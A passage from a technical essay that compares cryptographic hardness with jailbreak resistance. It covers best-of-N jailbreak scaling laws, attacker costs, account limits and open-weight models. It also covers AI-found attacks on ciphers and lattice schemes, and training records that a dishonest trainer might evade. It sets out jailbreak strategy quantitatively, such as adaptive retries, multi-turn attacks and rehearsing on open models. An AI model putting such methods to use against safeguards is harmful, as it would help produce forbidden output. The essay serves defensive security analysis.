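A developer who believed that a deployed model was hard to attack could make a claim that others could test, such as "If we train this model with fresh random numbers, no attacker using fewer than $2^{80}$ operations and a million queries has more than a one in 1,000 chance of getting it to answer a randomly chosen forbidden request."

Without the fresh random numbers, a program that prints a working jailbreak for one fixed model would refute the claim, just as a program can print the adversarial example for a fixed photograph. Cryptographers avoid this problem with hash functions by making claims about a function chosen at random from a large family.

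The claim would also have to meet the cryptographers' other requirements, including an adjustable parameter that, like key length, controls how hard an attack is. PIGuard shows that a typical filter is far from providing such a parameter.

Two published conjectures partly take this form. Mądry and colleagues invite others to refute their conjecture, which concerns real image classifiers but covers only first-order attackers. Bogdanov and colleagues' conjecture covers all efficient attackers, but it concerns random embeddings rather than trained models. Companies that pay for jailbreaks could turn their programmes into tests of hardness by publishing beforehand how much computation they think a successful attack requires.

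## What unlimited attempts do to a small chance of failure

If each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of making a model fail, an attacker who makes a million independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. By contrast, someone guessing a 128-bit key succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$ each time. After $2^{60}$ guesses, about a billion billion, the chance of having found the key is still only $2^{-68}$.

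The attacker needs roughly $1/p$ attempts in both cases, but reducing $p$ is much harder for the defender when the system is an AI model. Adding ten bits to a key divides $p$ by about a thousand and takes almost no effort. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that got past the model's refusals therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. If an attacker could retry independently, they would need about five times as many attempts, an increase a cryptographer could achieve by adding two or three bits to a key. OpenAI also runs classifiers and other checks on top of the model's refusals.

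### How success grows with the number of tries

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent language models up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each of 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6 per cent of the requests when asked once without alterations. It answered 41 per cent within 100 altered copies and 78 per cent within 10,000. GPT-4o answered half the requests within 100 tries, which cost $9.

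Newer models have replaced these, but how success grew with the number of tries is still informative. The models answered 41 per cent of the requests within 100 tries. If all the requests had been equally hard, almost none would have remained unanswered after 10,000 tries, since $0.59^{100}$ is about $10^{-23}$. In fact 22 per cent remained unanswered, because some requests succeed almost at once while others fail thousands of times.

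Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the share $S(N)$ of requests that succeed within $N$ tries:

$$-\ln S(N)=aN^{-b}.$$

A curve through the two Sonnet figures has $a\approx3.2$ and $b\approx0.28$. It gives 75 per cent at 6,000 tries, close to the measured 74 per cent. Extended further, it reaches 90 per cent at about 220,000 tries and 99 per cent at about a billion.

Nobody has tested the curve that far. Hughes and colleagues predicted text results at 10,000 tries from the first 1,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but they consistently underestimated success on the models that were jailbroken most often. The automatic grader also marked some harmless answers as successes, which stopped the search before those requests got their full 10,000 tries.

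Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain where a power law could come from. If a request has a chance $\theta$ of succeeding on each try, it survives $N$ tries with probability $(1-\theta)^N$, which is tiny unless $\theta$ is below about $1/N$. The survivors are therefore mostly requests with a very small $\theta$, and the growth of success depends on how many of those there are. If the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the share that survives is approximately

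$$1-S(N)\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, for example, 9 per cent of requests succeed on the first try, about 73 per cent within 100 and 89 per cent within 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in tries divides the number of survivors by 2.5.

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that ranking attacks by their success on a single try can give the wrong order for repeated tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another at first but overtook it by the fifteenth try.

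*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In its model, the chance of success per try follows a roughly log-normal distribution across requests, which contains fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution. The exponent then rises slowly with $N$, so the share of requests that have resisted every try eventually falls faster than any fixed power law predicts. Biroli fitted this distribution to small open models using up to 100 tries, and it predicted their results at 10,000. If it also holds for larger models, forecasts based on a power law underestimate what an attacker can achieve with many tries.

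### Attempts that build on earlier ones

All these curves assume independent attempts. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a thousand repeats count as one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report how many of the $N$ responses were distinct. When Hughes and colleagues tried 500 altered copies of each request on Gemini 1.5 Pro, they succeeded on 24 per cent of requests, about 3.5 times as many as when they repeated the original wording 500 times.

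Real attackers also learn from their failures. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) compares attackers who pick known jailbreaks at random with attackers who favour the ones that have worked so far. When only the ten weakest jailbreaks were available, the learning attackers succeeded about 50 per cent of the time on average across 15 models, compared with about 20 per cent for the random ones.

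An attacker who can respond to the model's answers may also do better than one who sends single messages. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a study of 15 models, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19 per cent for single messages to 11.16 per cent for conversations. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 2.74 to 24.68 per cent. However, three Amazon models resisted conversations better than single messages.

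Even a simple way of dropping bad candidates early can save an attacker a lot of money. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro by random search. An attacker who fully tests every candidate would spend about $6,200. An attacker who first tests each candidate on eight requests, and drops those that work on fewer than half, would spend $581. The random search found nothing for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so for these models they can estimate only that it would cost at least $14,200, at 95 per cent confidence. A better search method could cost less.

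One success also makes the next easier. When Hughes and colleagues reused a prompt that had worked, it worked again only about 20 per cent of the time. But if the prompt took 1,000 tries to find, a second success takes only about five more, and a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, saves far more tries.

People also share what they find. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some successful jailbreaks were made from parts that anyone could find on public forums and in code repositories within about 15 minutes. The relevant $N$ therefore includes the attempts of everyone who publishes their results. An attacker can also switch to another company's model, so if several models could answer a harmful request, the protection against it is only as strong as that of the least protected model.

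### Hours of expert work

When skilled people search for jailbreaks, their working time is a more useful measure than the number of prompts. By late 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The 10-minute jailbreak mentioned earlier used a publicly known weakness, while the one that took more than seven hours required a new technique. Differences in the models' capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness, and AISI attributes most of the rest to how much work developers put into their defences.

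The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, the equivalent of running one GPU for 80 years. Penligent, a security company, says that AISI nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

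Testers spent thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but this could not rule out a quick discovery after launch. If testers discover jailbreaks at a constant average rate, 3,000 hours without a discovery are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate of one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 equally skilled people who each spent an hour on the model after launch would make about ten discoveries in total.

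### Guarantees that limit the number of tries

A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so it would be useless as an encryption key. It can still protect a bank card, because the bank blocks the card after a few wrong guesses.

Cryptographers have turned this idea into a precise guarantee, called *password-authenticated key exchange*. Two parties who share a password use it to agree on a strong encryption key. In many simpler protocols, an eavesdropper can record a login and then test passwords against the recording at home. A password-authenticated exchange reveals nothing that the eavesdropper can feasibly use in this way, so every guess requires a new exchange with one of the parties. If passwords are chosen uniformly from a set of size $D$, an attacker who takes part in $q$ exchanges succeeds with probability at most about

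$$\frac qD+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the negligible chance of breaking the underlying cryptography. Three tries at a four-digit PIN succeed with probability 0.03 per cent.

This guarantee is computational because the attacker must solve a hard problem to test guesses offline. The hard problem does not stop online guessing, which *Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (2026) calls inevitable because the attacker logs in by the same means as an honest user. But the server detects each failed login and can respond, for example by blocking the account.

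The 0.03 per cent also applies to one account with a randomly chosen PIN. Someone who makes three guesses on each of a million accounts can expect to get into 300 of them. If one person in 50 chooses 1234, a single guess of 1234 succeeds 2 per cent of the time.

A similar limit could protect an AI model, even against an attacker who adapts. If each attempt has at most a chance $p$ of success, whatever the attacker has learned from earlier failures, then the chance that any of $q$ attempts succeeds is at most $qp$. The bound on $p$ is easy to prove for a PIN, because a wrong guess rules out one value and reveals nothing else. Nobody has proved such a bound for a language model, and a refusal may show the attacker what to change. At measured rates, an attacker who sends three single messages of the kind Cisco sent to Claude Opus 4.5 could have up to a 6.6 per cent chance of success, about 200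 times the figure for the PIN.

A provider could also make each attempt less likely to succeed than the last. If every failure halved the attacker's chance on the next attempt, the total chance would be at most

$$p+\frac p2+\frac p4+\cdots=2p,$$

even with unlimited attempts. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Nobody has shown that an attacker's chances fall anywhere near this quickly, and a new account might restore them.

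### When a provider can keep count

A company that runs a model on its own servers sees every request. It can limit how quickly each account sends them and close accounts that it suspects. But it has to work out which requests were attacks, which is harder than identifying a wrong password, something a login server can do with certainty.

Suppose it flags a share $d$ of failed attacks and closes an account after $k$ flags. An attacker then gets about $k/d$ attempts per account. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of accounts needed is about

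$$\frac{d}{kp}.$$

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and the company flags half of all failures and closes an account after three flags, the attacker gets six attempts per account and needs about 167 accounts. At $20 each, they cost about $3,300. If the company flags only one failure in 20, the attacker gets 60 attempts per account and needs 17 accounts, which cost about $340. The company can raise the price of an account by checking identities, and it can use the resulting estimate in a cost-based safety case. But these figures assume that the attacker doesn't already have a jailbreak from somebody else.

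Strict limits also lock out some honest users. Someone who sends 10,000 messages a year, with a one in 10,000 chance that the system wrongly flags each message, gets one false flag a year on average. About 8 per cent of such users would get three or more within a year and lose their accounts. Banks avoid much of this problem by resetting the count after a correct PIN. An AI company can't safely reset it after a harmless message, because an attacker can send harmless messages too.

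OpenAI also uses automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, which may reveal an attacker who spreads attempts over many chats. For GPT-5.6, it reserves the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted defenders. This reduces the number of people who can make attempts and makes it harder to replace a closed account. However, an attacker can still steal a trusted user's account, and someone banned by one company can still go to another.

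### Copies that nobody counts

Nobody counts the attempts people make on a downloaded model. The attacker is like a thief who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords and can test guesses against it at home. Only the time and cost of computing limit the number of tries. If a copy produces ten answers a second, the attacker can make 864,000 attempts a day. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of success, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one succeeds within a day.

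An attacker who has the weights doesn't need to guess. They can use a gradient search, or train the model further to remove its refusals altogether. AISI found that experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones. Open models are also catching up in ability. They lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and AISI reports that the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. Limiting attempts at a closed model therefore controls access to a given cyber ability only until an open model has it.

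Private copies can also help someone attack a model whose provider counts and limits attempts. The attacker can practise on a similar open model without being seen, then use the few allowed attempts on the jailbreaks that worked best. The limit still applies, but each attempt may be much more likely to succeed.

The same would happen to a closed model if somebody stole its weights. A website can make its users choose new passwords after its password file is stolen, but if a developer trains a new model, the thief can still attack the old one.

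## What AI attackers have done to hardness assumptions and defences

Cryptographers trust that a problem is hard because capable people have tried for years to solve it and failed. In 2026 AI models found weaknesses that people had missed, including some in cryptography that protects the internet today. Years of failed human attempts may therefore be weaker evidence of hardness than they once were, which matters to anyone who wants to base an AI guarantee on a hard problem.

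### New attacks on signatures and ciphers

HAWK is a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000.

HAWK relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that an attacker could exploit certain symmetries of a lattice if they could find one efficiently, but not whether they could do so for HAWK's lattice. Several copies of Mythos worked on this question together. One copy rejected the idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The human operator was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised on project management.

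For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected number of operations needed to recover the secret key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time and remains impractical against larger keys. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK over rival schemes.

Mythos also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher. AES-128 encrypts a message in ten rounds, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer. The best attacks on seven rounds look up values in a large precomputed table, and one stage had to try 256 possible values for an unknown. Mythos found a way to compute a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but together with some other optimizations it made the attack 200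 to 800 times faster.

That is a gain of about 8 to 10 bits, but nobody could carry out the attack. It needs the encryptions of $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choice, and collecting them would take over a million years at a billion billion messages a second.

| Target | Earlier attack | Attack by Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | $2^{64}$ operations | $2^{38}$ operations |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Needs $2^{105}$ chosen messages | Same messages, 200–800 times faster |
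| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | $2^{98}$ message pairs and $2^{86}$ work | Under $2^{30}$ messages and under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | Over $2^{70}$ message pairs and $2^{90}$ decryptions | Practical |

Checking such results can take longer than finding them. The model found the AES attack in a week, but nobody can run the attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. The HAWK attack is easier to check because it is a program that anyone can run to see whether it recovers the key.

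Other models can attack cryptography too. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) reports on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks. Five leading models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the schemes that already had known practical attacks, and between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes with no known practical attack. One model found an error in the published security proof of the KINDI encryption scheme. Koblitz and Menezes had complained that reviewers often don't read such proofs, but a model can read all of them.

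AI has also helped improve attacks on older, better-tested schemes. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor keys for 1,024-bit RSA with fewer resources. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) describes an August attack on McEliece, an encryption scheme that had resisted attack for almost 50 years. Preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find its key below the security level that NIST requires. The researchers behind that attack acknowledged help from AI in their proof.

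### Weaknesses that remain secret

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

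*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems or said whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely.

Outsiders have had to guess. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded from the NSA's accompanying advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already called for larger curves and long RSA keys. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), Bruce Schneier has heard from a reliable source that one of these curves, P-256, was broken, at least in the cryptographers' sense, which includes attacks that need too much computation for anyone to run.

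One of the schemes Valsorda suspects is Ed25519, which Garg and colleagues used for the signatures in the worked example of their construction. If somebody can forge those signatures with little computation, a bounded attacker in that example could fool the classifier on 90 per cent of images instead of 5. The theorem would still hold, because it requires only that some signature scheme be secure. A designer could switch to ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, but the inputs would be longer, because its shortest signatures are 19,360 bits, compared with 512 for Ed25519.

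### A false hypothesis and a galactic attack

Some of the year's results broke an assumption without making any real system easier to attack. This is possible because an attack can break asymptotic security without reducing concrete security at the parameter sizes real systems use.

The clearest example is the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps. Some methods are faster, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero.

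One of OpenAI's models has now disproved this hypothesis, ETH for short. The company published the result on 26 October 2026, along with a proof that a computer had checked. For every positive $c$, the new algorithm takes less than $2^{cn}$ time on large enough inputs. But Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so the limit covers every formula that fits in a computer.

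The refutation does affect theorems that rely on exponential hardness. For instance, Garg and colleagues made their signatures very short by assuming one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. Inverting a function can be expressed as solving a formula with about as many variables as the function takes steps to compute. If the number of steps is proportional to the length of the input, the new algorithm inverts the function in less than exponential time, so the function doesn't meet the assumption. Functions that take longer to compute might still meet it. Signatures of ordinary length, like those in the worked example, don't rely on this assumption.

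Anthropic published the other example on 30 November. Its model had found a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, the structured lattices behind NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The structure makes the standards efficient. A lattice of this kind consists of $k$ blocks of size $n$, and for a fixed $k$ the algorithm takes

$$n^{O(\log n)}=2^{O((\log n)^2)}$$

steps. This is quasi-polynomial, which is far slower growth than exponential.

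The $O$ hides a constant, which here is in the exponent. To see how much this matters, suppose the older attack takes $2^{n/2}$ steps and the new one takes $n^{16\log_2 n}$. These formulas are made up, but they give roughly the right picture at $n=256$, the size in use.

| Block size $n$ | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{128}$ | $2^{1024}$ |
| 1,024 | $2^{512}$ | $2^{1600}$ |
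| 4,096 | $2^{2048}$ | $2^{2304}$ |
| 16,384 | $2^{8192}$ | $2^{3136}$ |

The new attack has an advantage only when $n$ exceeds about 4,800. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that the standards set $n$ to 256, 512 or 1,024. ML-KEM and ML-DSA increase security by adding blocks while keeping $n$ at 256.

A panel of cryptographers saw the results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would actually need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the two standards, and calls it "galactic". It also reports that Anthropic found no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream systems based on either structured or unstructured lattices.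 *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that three of the four papers support the security of lattice cryptography.

An asymptotic attack can still be an early warning. In the made-up example, reducing the constant from 16 to 1 would cut the number of operations needed at $n=256$ to $2^{64}$. CIRG expects the real attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten the standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic said its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

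### Which assumptions are most exposed

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that we might live in, depending on which problems turn out to be hard:

- **Algorithmica.** Any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.
- **Heuristica.** Some of these problems have hard instances, but nobody can efficiently find them.
- **Pessiland.** It is easy to generate hard puzzles, but not hard puzzles together with their solutions, so one-way functions don't exist.
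- **Minicrypt.** One-way functions exist, and with them ordinary ciphers and digital signatures, but two strangers can't agree on a secret over a public channel.
- **Cryptomania.** Public-key encryption exists too, so strangers can agree on a secret.

Most cryptographers believe that we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. AI Frontiers argues that Minicrypt is the safer assumption. There are countless ways to scramble data, and it would be surprising if one method broke them all. Public-key encryption needs a problem with enough structure for the owner of the key to reverse the scrambling. That structure may also help an attacker, and people have found only a few such problems.

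The attacks of 2026 roughly fit this picture. Mythos broke HAWK by using a symmetry of its lattice, and the quasi-polynomial algorithm exploits the structure of module lattices but does not affect unstructured ones. AES lost a few bits of security, in a version with three rounds removed. The result on LEA is a partial exception, because it made an impossible attack on an unstructured cipher easy. However, that version of LEA was missing 11 of its 24 rounds.

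Results about AI systems also differ in how much they need.

| Result | Source | Assumption | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed inputs protect a classifier | Garg and colleagues | One-way functions | Minicrypt |
| Some robust classifiers are impossible to learn | Degwekar and colleagues | One-way functions | Minicrypt |
| Queries cannot reveal a planted flaw | Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | One-way functions | Minicrypt |
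| Mitigation works where detection fails | Gluch and Goldwasser | Computing on encrypted data, and two other advanced tools | Cryptomania |

The signature defence therefore relies on one of the safest assumptions. Bogdanov and colleagues' embeddings are riskier because they depend on a new conjecture that few people or AI systems have tried to refute.

If one-way functions did fail, defenders would lose the signatures, but nobody could use one-way functions to hide flaws or make robust classifiers unlearnable. In Algorithmica, a practical algorithm would make exact verification of a neural network fast, so defenders could quickly find out which inputs have adversarial examples. Attackers could find the examples just as easily, and only unconditional guarantees would remain.

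Garg and colleagues' converse theorem implies that a gap between bounded and unbounded attackers can't exist in Algorithmica or Heuristica. They left open whether one could exist in Pessiland.

### AI agents against defences for AI systems

AI Frontiers gives two reasons to expect AI to do well at breaking ciphers. Success is easy to check, so developers can reward a model for it in training, and they can train the model on easier versions of a cipher before harder ones. Both reasons apply at least as well to attacks on image classifiers, where a wrong label immediately shows that the attack worked. They apply less well to jailbreaks, because someone must judge whether an answer is harmful.

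*AutoAdvExBench* measured how well AI agents could break published defences against adversarial examples in 2025. The agent receives a defence and its code, and has to produce images that fool the defence. The agent that did best on simplified exercises broke 75 per cent of them but only 13 per cent of the real defences. A different model broke 54 per cent of the exercises and 21 per cent of the real defences. Much of the difficulty lay in getting messy research code to work with an attack. Models have become far better at programming since then, so the low figures for real defences are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

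*Claudini* showed that by 2026 AI agents were also inventing new ways to attack language models. Cryptographic schemes have held up much better than defences for AI systems. Mythos used $100,000 worth of computing to attack HAWK, and larger keys remained impractical to break. PIGuard was the most resistant filter in Nasr and colleagues' comparison, yet a language model's successful attacks on it took a median of 46 queries. HAWK still lost half of its security, even though its designers had a precise problem and years of public review, which the makers of a typical AI defence lack.

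### Did the assumptions fail, or did review work?

Anthropic describes the HAWK result as cryptographic research working as intended. NIST publishes candidates so that people will attack them before anybody relies on them, and SIKE was broken in the same way. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) likewise argues that stress-testing strengthens cryptography. Valsorda finds the lattice results reassuring, because they suggest that AI companies have tried hard to break ML-KEM and ML-DSA and found nothing worse.

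The undisclosed weaknesses are harder to call a success because they affect systems that people already use. The companies reported them privately, which gives defenders time. But finding a flaw after deployment can't help people whose encrypted messages an adversary has already recorded.

A simple calculation shows why AI changes the value of a long record. Suppose that a problem has survived an amount of effort $T$, that each further bit of effort has the same unknown chance of breaking it, and that all rates of success seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance that it survives a further effort of $xT$ is then

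$$\frac{1}{1+x}.$$

If 300 people have worked on a problem for 20 years, it has survived 6,000 researcher-years and has an even chance of surviving another 6,000. If AI adds 60,000 more instead, the chance drops to one in eleven. This estimate is too pessimistic for problems that have no fast solution, which no amount of effort would break, and too optimistic if AI can find methods that people would never think of. But it explains how the prospect of much more effort can make an old assumption doubtful without any new evidence against it.

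By the same reasoning, an assumption becomes more trustworthy once AI has attacked it at length without success, provided other people know about the attempts. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings on the undisclosed weaknesses and are withholding their methods. This may be responsible, but it prevents outsiders from judging which assumptions are still sound.

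Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography. How long people have to replace weak systems therefore depends partly on how well those models resist jailbreaks, and nobody has a hardness guarantee for that resistance.

HAWK supports the view that review worked, because nobody depended on its assumption when it broke. The undisclosed weaknesses affected assumptions that people already depended on, so they support the view that assumptions failed. An AI guarantee based on a new conjecture would be like HAWK only if its designers let people and AI systems attack it for a long time before deploying it.

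### Copying the remedies

CIRG advises organisations to choose the highest practical security level, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and design systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) calls the ability to replace schemes quickly the real measure of readiness.

Designers can protect signed inputs with a larger security margin. If the keys are twice as long as necessary, an attack that halves their effective length, like the one on HAWK, does no harm. A jailbreak filter has no comparable setting that designers could increase.

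A classifier can also require two valid signatures from schemes based on unrelated problems, so an attacker has to forge both. Martin reports that about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large network company, uses ML-KEM, typically alongside an older method.

Developers can stack two jailbreak filters in the same way and block whatever either one flags. An attack then has to get past both, so the pair is at least as hard to fool as the better filter alone. But two weak filters may still be weak together, since a single rewording can defeat both. A second filter can also add false alarms, whereas a second signature rejects no honest input. If each filter wrongly blocks 5 per cent of honest requests, the pair may block up to 10 per cent.

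AI companies can replace their defences faster than organisations can replace cryptographic algorithms. AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that integrating a new cryptographic algorithm takes 10 to 20 years. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells federal agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as they feasibly can by the end of 2030, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. By contrast, Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back with a new classifier within three weeks of withdrawing it. The model ran on the company's servers, so nobody had to update millions of devices.

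The difficulty is finding something better to switch to. Cryptographers can move from elliptic curves to lattices. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the haste because post-quantum algorithms are relatively new, but they have withstood years of public attack, whereas a new jailbreak classifier has usually been tested only by its maker. Ryan also warns that people who rush to change their keys or algorithms are more likely to lose data through a mistake than through the new lattice attack.

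### Decisions and secrets

AI guarantees can be easier to maintain than encryption in one important respect, because a classifier's decision has to withstand only the attacks that exist when the classifier makes it. A cipher has to withstand every attack discovered while the secret still matters, since adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. If a car checked a signed camera image in 2026 and correctly stopped at a junction, a method of forging the signature discovered in 2030 would not affect that decision.

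Suppose a secret has to last $S$ years and replacing the cryptography takes $M$ years. The secret is in danger if a practical attack arrives within

$$S+M$$

years, because somebody can record the last message sent under the old system and read it before the $S$ years are over. A decision made on the spot is in danger only if the attack arrives within $M$ years. For a medical record that has to stay private for 50 years, with a ten-year replacement, the assumption must hold for 60 years. For a hosted classifier that the developer can replace in a month, it must hold for a month at a time.

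This makes a computational guarantee more attractive for live decisions than the events of 2026 might suggest. But the developer has to learn of the attack before replacing anything. An attacker can keep using a secret discovery, and the defender's $M$ years or months start only when the attack becomes known.

Some decisions, like the loss of a secret, also can't be undone. Once a model has explained how to make a weapon, nobody can take the explanation back. Releasing a model's weights is the most far-reaching case. Anyone can keep a copy and attack it decades later with the methods and computers available then, just as a spy can store encrypted traffic to decrypt later. A safeguard in an open-weight model therefore has to resist future AI attackers for as long as the model's abilities are dangerous.

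## Which certificates survive which attackers

The guarantees discussed so far range from training against attacks, which aims to stop only first-order attackers, to exact verification and randomized smoothing, which stop even attackers with unlimited computing power who stay within the perturbation budget.

Researchers have proposed other guarantees for AI systems, including cryptographic records of what a computer did, debates between AIs, and limits on what an agent may do. These guarantees hold against very different attackers. Any of them can also fail if the program people run differs from the one in the proof. This has happened even to certificates that hold against attackers with unlimited computing power.

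### Records of training

Someone who buys a model may want proof that the seller trained it on the declared data and nothing else. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records evidence of this during training. For each update of the weights, it records a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain. The system replays a random 1 per cent of updates and compares the results with the record. It chooses these updates only after the trainer has committed to the outcome, so the trainer can't know in advance which updates are safe to cheat on. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent.

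The attacker here is a dishonest trainer who controls the code and the data, but who runs in polynomial time and can't forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash. If this trainer makes $k$ ordinary updates on undeclared data, the replays miss all of them with probability $0.99^k$, which is 99 per cent for one update and 0.7 per cent for 500. The protocol allows one attempt per registered run and treats an abandoned run as a failure, because a trainer who could secretly start again would keep trying until a run passed.

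A cleverer trainer would look for changes to the weights that leave the fingerprint the same. Such changes exist, because the fingerprint is a projection of each weight matrix onto fewer dimensions. Liu and Sharma prove that every such change must alter at least some number $G$ of the weights. Each replay also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly, so if the model has $N$ weights, the chance of catching a hidden change is at least

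$$0.01\times\frac{G}{N}.$$

If $G$ is 1,000 and the model has 2 billion weights, the guaranteed chance of detection is 5 in a billion per update. A trainer could make a million hidden updates, and the theorem would still allow a 99.5 per cent chance of escaping detection. The actual protection is probably much better, since the fingerprint caught every attack that Liu and Sharma optimised against it on a model with 100 million parameters. But this experimental evidence covers only particular attacks, and the proof adds little to it at realistic model sizes.

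The fast version of the system also relies on an assumption unlike the hard problems of cryptography. The program that signs the records runs on the trainer's own computer, with its keys hidden in scrambled code. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't extract the code, imitate it or change it unnoticed. A person or an AI skilled at reverse engineering might manage this. A slower alternative is to prove cryptographically that the signing program ran correctly.

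The buyer has to trust the starting weights as well. Liu and Sharma assume that a trainer can't hide much in them, because the buyer can inspect them. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that inspection can miss a planted flaw in some simple networks, so a cautious buyer would supply the random numbers used in training.

### Records of inference

People who use a model on someone else's server can't see which model answers them. A provider could show auditors a carefully tested model and then give customers a cheaper one. Cryptographic proofs can rule this out, but proving a single inference by a language model with up to 13 billion parameters takes around 15 minutes.

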